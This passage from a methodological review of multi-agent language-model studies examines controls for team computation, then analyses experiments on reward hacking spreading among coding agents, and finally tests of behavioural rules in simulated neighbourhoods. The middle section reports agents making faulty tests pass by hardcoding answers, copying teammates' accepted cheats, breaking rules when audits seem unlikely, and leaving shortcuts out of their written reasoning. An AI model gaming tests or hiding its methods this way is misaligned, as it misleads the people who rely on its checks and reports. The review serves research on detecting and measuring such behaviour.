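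If the single agent effectively sees only a degraded version of C, that version may contain less information about Y than the team's messages do, and the inequality then no longer favours the single agent. To test this, Tran and Kiela corrupted Qwen's reasoning before it gave its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. At 70%, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. The team also led when 70% of the tokens were masked, but by a smaller margin. The single agent stayed ahead when 30% or 70% of the tokens were deleted, and when irrelevant sentences were added at any level.

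This is only weak evidence that dividing context helps. The corruption affected the agents' thinking but not the messages they passed on, so the team could still do some reasoning in its messages. With 70% of its thinking tokens replaced, the team scored almost as well as it did with none replaced (22.9%). The single agent scored 20.0%, the same as it did with a thinking budget of 100 tokens.

### The PACE synthesis

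Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gathered results for 516 combinations of team, model and test from nine published studies and compared them with three kinds of baseline. The first is a greedy pass, a single answer in which the model always picks the most likely token. The second is a sampled baseline, which combines several independent answers, usually by a vote. The third controls either thinking tokens or the number of iterations. The differences below are the team's accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points. The last two columns are recalculated from the published study averages.

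| Baseline | Comparisons | Average difference | Each study weighted equally | Without Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single greedy pass | 358 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sampled | 360 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −3.8 |
| Thinking tokens or iterations controlled | 114 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues supplied 180 of the 358 comparisons between a team and a single agent's greedy pass. Without their results, teams and single agents are almost level in these comparisons. The teams' deficit against sampled baselines also shrinks, but most of it remains.

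Those 180 comparisons come from testing five team designs with four models on nine tests, so each baseline score appears in five comparisons. Treating them as 180 independent observations would be pseudoreplication. Some of the results may also reflect broken software. One team built on a small Llama model scored between 5% and 25% on six tests where the model alone scored between 40% and 86%. Leaving out the nine comparisons for that team changes the average difference from a greedy pass from −3.2 to −2.4.

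The three averages come from different sets of studies, so the smaller deficit in the last row doesn't mean teams do better when computation is controlled. Tran and Kiela supplied 96 of those 114 comparisons, including 16 at the faulty budget of 100 tokens, where teams led by an average of 7.7 points. Without those 16, the average would be −2.7.

Five studies tested a single agent with both a greedy pass and a sampled baseline, which allows a fairer comparison with teams. Teams beat the greedy pass in 123 cases, but in 53 of these they failed to beat the sampled baseline. Many of those 53 leads over the greedy pass were small enough to be due to chance. The team's score is the same in both comparisons, so the difference between them shows only how much sampling helps a single agent.

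Teams did worse on average than one agent in all eight studies with a sampled or controlled baseline. If positive and negative averages were equally likely, all eight would have the same sign less than 1% of the time. But the nine studies aren't a random sample, since six were sceptical audits and there was no systematic search. The result also depends on counting Tran and Kiela's sequential team, which the synthesis describes as closer to one agent thinking for longer. Without that team, the average for Tran and Kiela's study becomes slightly positive (+0.2).

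### Where teams still do better

Some of the teams' advantages disappear when they are compared with a vote over five single-agent passes instead of with one pass. On a set of very hard maths questions, teams beat a single pass by 2.5 points but only tied with the vote. On the SMFR test, they beat a single pass by 3.8 points but trailed the vote by 2.1. One team designed by human experts scored 96.5% on SMFR, compared with 57.0% for the vote, but it had specialised tools that the single agent lacked, which may explain the difference.

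Teams look more promising on tasks that split into parallel parts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found gains in financial reasoning, where agents could work on separate parts, and losses in software planning, where each step depends on the last. In another study, debate beat a vote of ten by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and a layered team beat it by 2.7, though the computation was only roughly comparable.

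The theoretical case for teams is clearest when agents hold different evidence, because their messages can then carry new information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five agents choose among four candidates. All five agents see four criteria that favour the wrong candidate. Another six criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of these.

| Condition (Llama 3.1 8B, 200 puzzles) | Accuracy |
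|---|---|
| Five agents vote without talking | 7.7% |
| Five agents debate | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages from unrelated puzzles | 24.8% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

Debate beat both voting and a vote of 30 answers, which scored 1.0% using nearly as many tokens as debate. Guessing would have scored 25%. The evidence all agents had in common pointed to the wrong candidate, so anything that disturbed their agreement could raise the score, including irrelevant messages. Every agent mentioned both of its private criteria in only 6% of puzzles. Beating a control matched for computation therefore doesn't show that agents exchanged useful information.

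### A design with four arms

An experiment with four arms can separate most of these explanations. Suppose a five-agent debate uses 20,000 tokens per question and every arm answers the same questions. The scores are invented.

| Arm | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | One agent answers once | 60% |
| B | One agent spends 20,000 tokens reconsidering its answer | 65% |
| C | Five agents spend 20,000 tokens in total, each reconsidering alone, and then vote | 70% |
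| D | Five agents spend 20,000 tokens in total, read one another's answers as they revise, and then vote | 72% |

The team's advantage over a single answer is D − A, or 12 points, which is the sum of three differences:

- **B − A (5 points)** is the effect of giving one agent more computation.
- **C − B (5 points)** is the effect of spending the same computation on several separate attempts and pooling them.
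- **D − C (2 points)** is the effect of letting the agents read one another's answers.

Tran and Kiela's main comparison corresponds to D − B. It combines the effects of interaction and separate attempts, so even a clear win for teams would not have shown that interaction caused it.

Agents revise their answers as often in arm C as in arm D, so the two arms differ mainly in whether agents read one another. The solo-writing condition in Zheng and colleagues' study of questionnaire drift served the same purpose. Arm C could instead use its tokens for 22 single answers, but comparing it with arm D would then test whether conversation is a better use of tokens than more samples.

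Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran something close to this design with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. A single greedy answer scored 40.8%, a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1% and debate scored 56.7%. The debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The experiment had no real equivalent of arm B, because the agent told to think longer used slightly fewer tokens than the one that wasn't. Raising a limit or changing a prompt doesn't guarantee that an agent uses more computation, so researchers need to measure how much each arm uses.

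The experiment also had a placebo debate, in which agents read messages about other questions. It scored 55.0%, so the content of the messages seems to have added little. The 95% interval for debate's score minus the vote's was −6.5 to +3.5 points, too wide to rule out the 2-point effect in the invented example. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 1,600 questions.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three of the arms using 23 small models on four tests. One agent averaged 80.4%, a debate between three agents averaged 84.4%, and a vote over nine independent answers averaged 84.8%. Debating led agents to fix more answers than they spoiled, but voting worked just as well.

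The debate and the vote generated about the same number of tokens. But the debate used 3.4 times as many when the tokens agents read are also counted, so "equal computation" depends on what the researcher counts. Unequal context can also bias a comparison against the team. Some debates had grown too long for the models' context windows, and fixing this closed a 1.8-point gap between debate and voting.

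Social simulations usually have no correct answer to vote on, but they can use the same four arms. In the fishing village, each agent in arm C could write privately about the lake and propose a quota, and the software would impose the median. If the median quota saved as many fish as a message board did, the benefit would come from pooling the agents' judgements, and they wouldn't need to talk.

### When matching removes part of the effect

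Interaction may improve accuracy by making agents do more computation. For example, an agent that reads a good objection might use another 2,000 tokens to check its answer. That extra computation is a step on the causal path from interaction to accuracy. A fixed budget for the team could cut the check short, and the experiment would then understate the effect of interaction.

Researchers can avoid this by letting the team run freely and recording how many tokens it uses on each question. They then compare the team with two groups of agents that don't interact. The first group also runs freely, so this comparison gives the total effect of interaction, including any extra thinking it prompts. The second group has to use as many tokens on each question as the team did. If the second group matches the team's accuracy, extra thinking is enough to produce the team's gain over the first group, although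 the agents might not have done that thinking without the conversation.

The right control depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to replace its single agent with a team needs D − A and the difference in cost. To conclude that a team is the best use of its money, it should also compare the team with the best single-agent system available at the same price. A researcher who claims that interaction improves accuracy needs arm C, and one who claims that agents learn from what others write also needs the placebo. A team might also be worth using because its agents work in parallel and finish sooner, but none of the nine studies in the synthesis controlled for time.

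## Cheating in teams of coding agents

Replacing one agent with a team usually changes the instructions as well as the computation, because agents need to know how their team works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether coding agents pick up cheating from one another. Early on, one extra sentence in the team's instructions produced what looked like an effect of being in a team.

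### The task and the shared record

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could see the tests for it, one of which was wrong. The problems come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which alters an expected answer in the tests for ordinary coding problems, for example so that a function that should return 4 has to return 5. Every correct program fails that test. An honest agent submits a correct program anyway or stops and reports the fault, while a cheating agent makes the faulty test pass, for instance with code that recognises the test's input and returns the wrong answer. The instructions forbade this in every condition. Researchers use the term reward hacking for passing an automated check by cheating on the task.

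Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. The software accepted whatever passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheating programs and rejected correct ones.

The count of cheats began with a detection program that flagged suspicious submissions. Language models that did not know the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. Experiments 1 to 14 all used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which supplied 80% of the agents.

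Many of the experiments had no live teammates. Vaid planted a record containing a cheat that a real agent had written earlier, and changed one feature of that record per condition. The agents that read it could not affect one another, so each session was a separate run, and 84 sessions can count as 84 observations. Observations within a run are dependent only in the experiments with live teams and networks.

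### An instruction that looked like a team effect

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, which worked on each problem for three rounds. In the first round 33% cheated, even though the shared record was empty and no agent could have copied a teammate. This may suggest that agents behave worse when they know they are part of a team.

But the team, unlike the single agents, was told that a submission was labelled accepted when the code passed the visible tests. This was meant to explain the labels in the record, but it also implies to an agent facing a faulty test that a cheat will be accepted.

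Experiment 3 included two conditions to check this. Vaid gave the sentence to 68 single agents, and 30 of them cheated. Another 68 agents were in a team with an empty record but did not get the sentence, and 4 of them cheated. Together with the earlier results, this fills in four combinations:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7% | 44% (30 of 68) |
| In a team, with an empty record | 6% (4 of 68) | 33% |

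Adding the sentence to the instructions raises cheating by 37 points for single agents and 27 for teams. Using a team instead of a single agent lowers cheating by 1 point without the sentence and by 11 with it. The instructions therefore caused the apparent team effect.

The evidence has a gap, though, because the 30 and the 4 differ in both the sentence and the team. If the sentence adds S points, the team adds T, and the two effects are additive, the original puzzle gives S + T = 33 − 7 = 26 and the comparison in Experiment 3 gives S − T = 44 − 6 = 38. Then S = 32 and T = −6, so the sentence still accounts for all of the increase.

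The 26 is the less reliable of the two numbers because it comes from separate experiments. The first experiment used 20 problems and the team experiment used 17. The detection program also changed in between, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 78% to more than 99%. The readers would have removed the false flags, but they saw only a tenth of the unflagged submissions, so any cheats that the early version missed would make the 7% too low. Running all four combinations together on the same problems, with 68 agents in each (272 in total), would remove these doubts.

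Vaid describes the cheating in the first round as spontaneous, which is true in the sense that nobody had shown the agents a cheat. But without the sentence, cheating was rare in teams too.

It is not surprising that one sentence in a prompt can have such a large effect. Zhong and colleagues found that stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on a set of problems with contradictory tests. The stricter prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Wording also matters outside coding. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), agents bought office supplies under a rule that required them to use certified vendors, who charged nearly twice as much. Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule every time when the prompt only stated it, but 34% of the time when the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was small.

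Anyone comparing a team with a single agent should therefore give both the same description of how their work will be judged, even if that description seems like neutral background. Some sentences make no sense for a single agent, such as one saying that teammates will read its code. A team that isn't given the sentence can then serve as the control, as it did here.

### Seeing an accepted cheat

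In the study's most quoted result, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. These figures appear to come from the live teams, where nobody assigned which agents would see a cheat.

That matters because everyone in a team works on the same problem. If a problem makes the shortcut tempting, some agents will cheat in the first round and others will cheat in the second, whether or not they read the record. If every agent had a 33% chance of cheating in the first round on every problem, an agent with 15 teammates would see an entirely honest record 0.2% of the time, and an agent with 3 teammates 30% of the time. Honest records must therefore come mostly from small teams, or from problems on which agents rarely cheat. If they come from such problems, the 4% would be low even if agents ignored each other.

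The planted records avoid this problem because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat. In Experiment 16, 96% of agents cheated when the record contained an accepted cheat, and 44% did when it contained none. The effect is still large, but it is 52 points rather than 90. Single agents that got the acceptance sentence also cheated 44% of the time, so that sentence may well have caused most of the cheating in the control condition too.

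Another experiment tested whether the effect lasts. In one conversation, agents solved a first problem while seeing either an accepted cheat or an empty record, then a second problem with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated, against 32% of the others. The experimenter assigned the first record, so the difference is an effect of the earlier exposure. But an agent that cheated on the first problem could still see its own cheat in the conversation, so the result does not show that the agents had acquired a lasting habit. In a follow-up, Vaid gave the second problem to a new agent that could see only the notes the first agent had chosen to pass on, not the conversation.

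### Labels, attribution and warnings

Several experiments kept the cheat in view and changed what surrounded it.

| Experiment | What Vaid changed | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The cheat was labelled accepted, labelled rejected, or unlabelled | The verdict, in the two labelled conditions |
| 4 | The cheat appeared as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt, and an agent or the experimenters had written it | Whose work it seemed to be |
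| 5 | Vaid removed the labels, removed the acceptance sentence, or added an honest agent's note | Each feature of the accepted record separately |
| 8 | A warning appeared in the record, in the team chat or nowhere, and the cheat was labelled accepted or unlabelled | Where the warning was, and whether a label weakened it |
| 9 | The cheat was accepted, rejected, or accepted and then reversed after an audit | Withdrawal of an earlier acceptance |

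Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled accepted, and most copied one labelled rejected. In Experiment 3, the unlabelled record also lacked the acceptance sentence, so either the missing label or the missing sentence could have caused a difference between it and the accepted record. Experiment 5 therefore removed the label and the sentence one at a time.

Agents that copy a teammate's accepted code might be following the group, or they might copy any accepted example. To distinguish these explanations, the attribution experiment presents similar code as the agent's own earlier attempt, so the agent still sees an accepted example but not one from a teammate.

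In Experiment 9, adding a line about an audit reduced copying. The line stated that the acceptance had been reversed and that the teammate responsible had been penalised, so the experiment tested the reversal and the penalty together. A version without the penalty would show whether the reversal alone reduces copying.

Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly every cheat. Of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat, 34% cheated. Judging how much protection rejection gives requires knowing how often these agents would have cheated with an empty record. With no cheat in view, the rate of cheating ranged from 6% to 44%, depending largely on the acceptance sentence. The rejected cheat had no influence if the baseline for the reviewer experiment was 34%, and a great deal if it was 6%. Agents with the same reviewer and an empty record would be the matched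 control.

The experiments on warnings show how to find and remove a confounder. A warning from an honest agent failed to reduce cheating when it appeared as a note in the record (Experiment 5), but worked when it appeared in a team chat (Experiment 6). Agents may pay more attention to chat, but Experiment 6 also used a record with no labels and no acceptance sentence, which could explain the difference too. Experiment 8 separated the two factors by testing each kind of warning with and without an accepted label. Vaid concludes from the experiments together that a warning works before the system accepts a cheat and largely fails afterwards. The label does seem to have been what mattered, but the claim about timing goes a little further than the design, which varied whether there was a label and not whether the warning or the acceptance came first.

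### Permission or method

An accepted cheat could lead other agents to cheat in two ways. It could act as permission, by showing that the system accepts the shortcut, or it could supply a method, by showing working code to an agent that would not have thought of it. Stricter acceptance rules would help if agents are responding to permission, but if they are responding to the method, someone has to remove the cheat from the record, however it is labelled.

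There is good evidence that permission affects whether agents cheat. Adding the acceptance sentence alone, which contains no code, raised cheating among single agents to 44%. Changing only the code's label also changed how many agents copied it, as did the line about the audit.

Agents also copied cheats that had been rejected, which suggests that they took a method from the record rather than permission, since a rejection ought to remove any permission. This evidence is imperfect because the instructions still said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. An agent could run the tests, see its teammate's code pass, and reasonably suspect that the rejection label was wrong or referred to something else. The instructions would also have led some of these agents to cheat even if the record had been empty.

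The rates for the other combinations are roughly 6% with neither permission nor method, 44% with permission alone, and 96% with both. The argument depends on the rate for a method without permission. The unlabelled record without the sentence comes closest to that condition. Vaid used such a record in the chat experiment, where a warning reduced cheating, so at least some agents must have copied the method when nothing indicated that anyone had accepted it. Even then, agents could infer from a teammate's decision to submit the code that cheating is tolerated. The unattributed snippet in Experiment 1 is a cleaner case because the agent has no teammate's example to follow.

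A direct test would vary permission and exposure to the cheating code separately. Half of the agents would read that the project lead accepts code written only to pass the tests, and half would read that the lead does not. Within each half, some would see a teammate's cheat in full, some would learn that a teammate had cheated but not see the code, and some would see honest code of the same length. Experiment 17 edited the permission, for example by naming the project lead as the one who had accepted the work. All of its edited records included the code, so the experiment can compare kinds of permission but cannot isolate the effect of seeing the code.

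The answer probably also depends on how hard the shortcut is. Returning a particular answer for a particular input takes no special knowledge, and many agents did it unprompted, so the planted code in Vaid's experiments served more to remind agents of the shortcut than to teach it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied shortcuts that interfere with the testing software and take more skill. They trained small models until the models cheated, then gave the resulting code to other agents as examples of work that had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one model's shortcut in 52–85% of its submissions and the other's in 15–19%. Both sets of examples had passed the tests, so the gap is hard to explain by agents thinking the shortcut was allowed. Hu and colleagues suggest that the first shortcut looked like ordinary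 testing infrastructure while the second looked out of place. However, the examples came from different models and may have differed in other ways.

Another result from the same study favours something like permission as the explanation. When agents passed code down a chain, one shortcut spread further as the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

Vaid also examined a model's internal activations with a difference-of-means probe. The researcher averages the activations over two sets of examples and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. The probe then measures how far the activations on a new problem lie along that direction. This can show that a model's activations differ between two records. It can't easily separate the two explanations, because an accepted cheat changes both the permission and the available method, and either could move the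 activations. To test whether the direction affects cheating, a researcher would have to shift the activations along it without changing the prompt and see whether the model cheats more. Vaid ran the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, which gave single replies without using tools, rather than on gpt-5.6-luna, which produced most of the results. Agents' explanations of their own behaviour can't replace this kind of evidence, because the models that Hu and colleagues trained often left the shortcut out of their written reasoning.

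### Twelve networks of 256 agents

Experiment 14 tested whether one cheat can spread through a large group. Each network had 256 positions, one of them occupied by a planted cheater. In the clustered networks, the positions formed a grid that wrapped around at the edges, so every agent had six neighbours. In the other networks, the links were random. Honest agents either stayed silent or posted warnings.

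This experiment accounts for 9,167 of the study's 20,111 agents, but Vaid counts each agent once per round. There were 2,292 distinct agents over four rounds, or 191 in each of 12 networks. The remaining 65 positions in each network would fit the planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The counts also imply that eight networks worked on one problem and four on another. If the networks were divided evenly among the four combinations of network type and warning condition, each combination had two networks on the first problem and one on the second.

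The main tests compare agents working on the same problem, and the pooled analysis also allows for differences between experiments and models. Neither includes a term for the network, so both treat agents in the same network as independent, which contradicts the hypothesis being tested. If cheating spreads between neighbours, a network where it catches on early will have far more cheats than one where it dies out.

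#### Clustered and random networks

Agents cheated 34% of the time in one type of network and 26% in the other. There were only four networks of each type on the first problem, so one network with a cheating rate 32 points higher than the others of its type would create an 8-point gap by itself. A test that treated the roughly 3,000 observations for each type as independent would ignore this, and would put the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at less than one in a billion.

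Even a small correlation between observations from the same network would greatly reduce the effective sample size. Each network supplied 764 observations, so an intraclass correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of 1 + 763 × 0.01, or about 8.6. The 3,000 observations would then carry about as much information as 350 independent ones, and contagion could easily produce a much higher correlation. If networks of the same type had a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting an 8-point difference 80% of the time would take about 25 networks of each type. The existing data are therefore not enough to determine whether clustering affects the spread of cheating.

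#### Cheating neighbours

The other main result is that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Nobody assigned agents to have a cheating neighbour, so the difference may not be due to influence. Studies of people face the same difficulty. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that without strong assumptions, it is generally impossible to separate influence between friends from the tendency of similar people to become friends. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, compared observational estimates with a randomised experiment on Facebook and found that the simplest estimates overstated the influence of peers by 320%.

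In Vaid's networks, similar agents could not choose each other, because the agents were copies of one model and did not choose their neighbours. But all the agents in a network work on the same problem, so the networks are still subject to what *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding, in which connected individuals share circumstances that affect them all.

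The two problems had very different results, with no cheating in any of the 3,055 observations on the second. If the 44% and the 2% combine both problems, some of the gap comes from the difference between the problems rather than from neighbours' influence. For example, if agents ignored each other and each cheated 30% of the time on the first problem, about 88% of the agents on that problem would have at least one cheating neighbour among six. Those agents would cheat 30% of the time. The agents without a cheating neighbour would be the other 12% plus nearly everyone on the second problem, and only 6% of them would cheat, so a large gap would appear without any contagion.

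Something like this seems to have happened in the first round, when 11% of agents cheated, or about 21 in each network of 191. At most six agents in each network could have seen the planted cheat, so at least 15 of the other 185, or 8%, cheated without seeing one. The 2% rate for agents without a cheating neighbour is much lower, probably because it also covers later rounds or the second problem. Vaid suggests that being in a large team or seeing teammates fail could explain the early cheating.

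Time is another shared circumstance. Agents in later rounds have more neighbours that have already cheated, so anything else that raises cheating over time will look like influence from neighbours.

The existing data allow a better comparison, between the planted cheater's neighbours and all other agents in the first round. Only the neighbours are exposed to a cheat in that round, and every position on the grid is equivalent, so the comparison is a randomised test of exposure if the cheater's position was chosen at random. Across the eight networks on the first problem, up to 48 agents saw the cheat and about 1,480 did not. The agents can count as separate observations because none has yet reacted to another live agent.

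For later rounds, *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) provides a general method. The researcher defines exposures determined by the random assignment, such as being next to a planted cheater or two steps away, and uses the known design to estimate the effect of each. A neighbour's own decision to cheat can't define such an exposure because it isn't randomly assigned.

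Neither comparison shows how much of the cheating in a network was due to the planted cheat. Since so many agents cheated without seeing it, some networks might have filled with cheats anyway. Measuring its effect would require running networks without a planted cheater as well, with enough networks of each kind to compare them using one total per network.

### Other problems, models and shortcuts

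The planted records support the claim that seeing an accepted cheat makes cheating much more common among gpt-5.6-luna agents solving small programming problems with a faulty test. Anything beyond that is less certain, even for other problems of the same kind. Each network on the second problem also contained a planted cheater, but none of its neighbours cheated in the first round. Some would have if they had copied it at anything like the 96% rate of Experiment 16.

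Most of the other experiments used 14 problems with six repeats of each, so they cover more problems than the network experiments. But Vaid's pooled model lets only the baseline rate of cheating vary between problems and treats the effect of exposure as the same for all of them, although the effect was different on the second problem. As with the wording of personas, adding more problems would strengthen the general claim more than adding more agents per problem.

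The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. With 84 agents in a condition, the upper bound on its cheating rate there is 3.5%. One of the pooled analyses leaves out any model that never cheated in either condition, because an odds ratio can't be calculated from two zeros. Its average therefore describes only models that sometimes cheat. Using the difference in cheating rates between conditions would have kept Claude in, with an effect of zero.

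It would be a mistake to conclude that Claude agents resist cheating teammates and OpenAI's agents don't. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse:

| Model | Copied the first source | Copied the second source | Cheated after a failed test, with a third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52–85% | 15–19% | 34–43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15–17% | 8–12% | 36–52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69–77% | 15–28% | 54–67% |
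| GPT-5.5 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 25–30% |

The ranges cover 3, 5 or 10 examples of the source's code. The last column counts only cases in which the agent's first submission failed. The agent could then see the error and try again. The third source was a Gemini agent that had picked up the second source's shortcut through a chain of other agents.

GPT-5.5 almost never copied until its code failed a test. Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate of copying can also reflect a lack of skill, since an agent that can't get the shortcut to work isn't counted. Vaid's agents could run the tests before submitting, which makes their situation more like the one in the last column. The two studies also used different versions of each company's models and different shortcuts, and either difference could explain the reversal.

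A small test by a software developer has the same ambiguity. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, asked Claude Code to fix a failing test 200 times. In some runs, the code already contained a similar shortcut marked as approved. No run copied it, and none of the 80 runs that had the old shortcut in their code removed it. Mawer concludes that cheating spreads through a team's acceptance rules rather than its code. But the agents ran on two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in Vaid's experiments even when it could see the acceptance rule. Repeating the 200 runs with gpt-5.6-luna would show whether the setting or the model made the difference.

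Outside programming, Okamoto and colleagues also found that agents broke rules more often after learning what had happened to their peers, such as another agent escaping an audit. Compliance under the same conditions ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across twelve models, and the models differed in which kind of pressure affected them most. A ranking of models based on one shortcut or one kind of pressure may therefore not hold for another. An experiment could measure how much of the disagreement between Vaid's study and that of Hu and colleagues comes from the models by giving the same models Vaid's faulty tests and Hu and colleagues' shortcuts, with the same instructions and chances to retry.

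## Behavioural rules tested with matched runs and traces

Vaid's planted records show that seeing an accepted cheat makes agents cheat more, but not whether they respond to the permission or to the code. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) propose RePair, a method for testing possible mechanisms. They write a proposed mechanism into the agents' profiles as a single sentence, compare runs with and without it, and then search the logs for the behaviour that the mechanism requires.

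The tests covered 23 such rules in four simulated worlds: a residential block that households can leave, a game about paying into a shared project, a group discussion, and a version of the shared-project game in which players keep changing groups.

### The four steps

The researchers first calibrate a baseline using runs that contain no rule, so they can't pick settings that favour one. Before the first run, they list the settings they may adjust, the actions agents must be able to take, and how much room the outcome needs to rise or fall. They then adjust one setting at a time. On the residential block, households that could take any number of actions per period filled their time with conversation and routine, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six runs. When households had to pick a single action, they appeared in all six, so the researchers kept that setting. Reading the logs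 by hand, they also found that the software had failed to carry out some decisions to move.

During calibration, the researchers also excluded any model that failed the checks or whose households rarely moved, which left only four of the twelve candidates on the residential block. The results therefore apply to models that respond to this setting, not to language models in general.

In the second step, the researchers write each mechanism as one sentence and register whether it should raise or lower the outcome. They also prepare other wordings of each sentence that express the same attitude, held by the same people, about the same thing.

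The third step compares matched runs. Each configuration fixes the model and the wording of the rule, the profiles and the description of the world. One run adds the rule to every agent's profile and the baseline run leaves it out. The effect of rule r in configuration i is

δ<sub>i</sub>(r) = σ<sub>r</sub> [Y<sub>i</sub>(r) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0)],

where Y is the outcome and σ<sub>r</sub> is +1 if the researchers predicted a rise and −1 if they predicted a fall. A positive δ therefore always means a change in the predicted direction. The rule's effect is the average over configurations, and its 90% interval comes from resampling whole configurations. Liu and colleagues call an effect established if that interval lies entirely in the predicted direction. They rank rules by "control power", the average effect divided by the standard deviation of δ.

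The baseline has one sentence fewer, so this step measures the effect of adding that sentence compared with adding nothing. On the residential block, a neutral sentence about neighbours would be a closer control, because any mention of neighbours might make agents pay more attention to them.

The fourth step inspects the traces, to see whether agents did what the mechanism says they should and in the right order.

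Earlier work has also fixed hypotheses before running simulated agents. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) built a system that wrote causal hypotheses and an analysis plan, ran the experiment and estimated the effects, for example in a negotiation over a mug. They also asked GPT-4 to predict the effects without running the simulations. It usually got the direction right, but its predictions were on average 13 times too large, so the simulations provided information that asking the model did not.

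### Eight rules on one residential block

The block represents a neighbourhood in mid-century America. It has 32 homes, 30% of them occupied by Black households at the start, and a run lasts twenty half-year periods. In each period a household learns about its neighbours and recent departures, then picks one of eleven actions. The software fills vacated homes in pairs, one with a white household and the other with a Black household.

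The outcome is the departure-rate gap, which is the white departure rate minus the Black departure rate. Each group's rate is its number of departures divided by its number of household-periods (one for each period a household was present). Each of the twelve configurations had one baseline run and one run per rule, for a total of 108 runs.

| Rule (what the family feels or expects) | White rate | Black rate | Effect on the gap | Control power |
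|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no rule | 5.8% | 3.4% | – | – |
| **Predicted to widen the gap** | | | | |
| Dislikes being outnumbered by another group | 11.2% | 5.2% | +3.6 | 1.30 |
| Dislikes living beside unlike families | 12.7% | 5.9% | +4.3 | 1.09 |
| Prefers a majority of its own group | 8.7% | 3.8% | +2.4 | 0.72 |
| Expects similar neighbours to leave soon | 10.4% | 5.9% | +2.1 | 0.57 |
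| **Predicted to narrow the gap** | | | | |
| Wants its children to grow up in a mixed area | 3.8% | 3.1% | +1.7 | 0.65 |
| Feels attached to the house and street | 3.5% | 2.4% | +1.4 | 0.52 |
| Thinks better of new neighbours after meeting them | 5.4% | 3.3% | +0.3 | 0.10 |
| Counts on neighbours to look out for the block | 4.8% | 2.5% | +0.2 | 0.06 |

Effects are in percentage points per period, and positive values are changes in the predicted direction. All four widening rules and the wish for a mixed area have established effects. The effect of attachment to the house is borderline, as Liu and colleagues report that its interval reaches zero, but the published effect and control power imply an interval from about 0.1 to 2.7.

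Dislike of unlike families has the largest average effect but ranks second, because its effect varied more between configurations (a standard deviation of 3.9 points, against 2.8 for the first rule). With only one run of each kind per configuration, some of that variation is chance. The control powers of the first two rules each have a standard error of about 0.4, so their order is uncertain. All eight rules share the same baseline runs, so an unusually small baseline gap would overstate the effect of every rule that widens the gap and understate the effect of every rule that narrows it.

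Preferring one's own group and expecting neighbours to leave widen the gap by similar amounts, 2.4 and 2.1 points, but the traces show different patterns of departure. The preference raises the rate at which white households leave by 2.9 points and the Black rate by only 0.4. The expectation raises these rates by 4.6 and 2.5 points, and also makes households leave sooner. The average departure comes at period 7.1, compared with 10.6 in the baseline and 10.5 if departures were spread evenly over the twenty periods.

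The two weakest rules also differ. The rule about counting on the neighbours lowered the white rate by 1.0 points and the Black rate by 0.9, so it kept households of both groups in place and hardly changed the gap. The rule about meeting new neighbours changed little. The traces suggest this is because households spent 34% of their actions on neighbours, compared with 43% in the baseline. The theory is that contact improves attitudes, but this rule reduced contact, so the runs did not test the theory.

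Under the strongest rule, a dislike of being outnumbered, the departure rate rose by 5.4 points for white households and 1.8 points for Black households. This is puzzling because 70% of households are white at the start, so the rule initially gives only Black households a reason to leave. White households may have become the minority later, which at the reported rates would happen about halfway through a run. The models may also have been reproducing the history of white flight, which the setting brings to mind, instead of following the rule. Sorting departures by whether the household was outnumbered at the time would help to distinguish these explanations.

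Across all four worlds, 12 of the 23 rules passed, meaning that their 90% intervals lay entirely in the predicted direction. Five of the eight rules passed on the residential block, three of the five in the shared-project game, one of the five in the discussion and three of the five with changing groups. If no rule had any effect, we would expect only one or two to pass. Rules like these can therefore change collective outcomes, but passing does not yet show the process by which they do so.

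### How conclusions settled in the public-goods game

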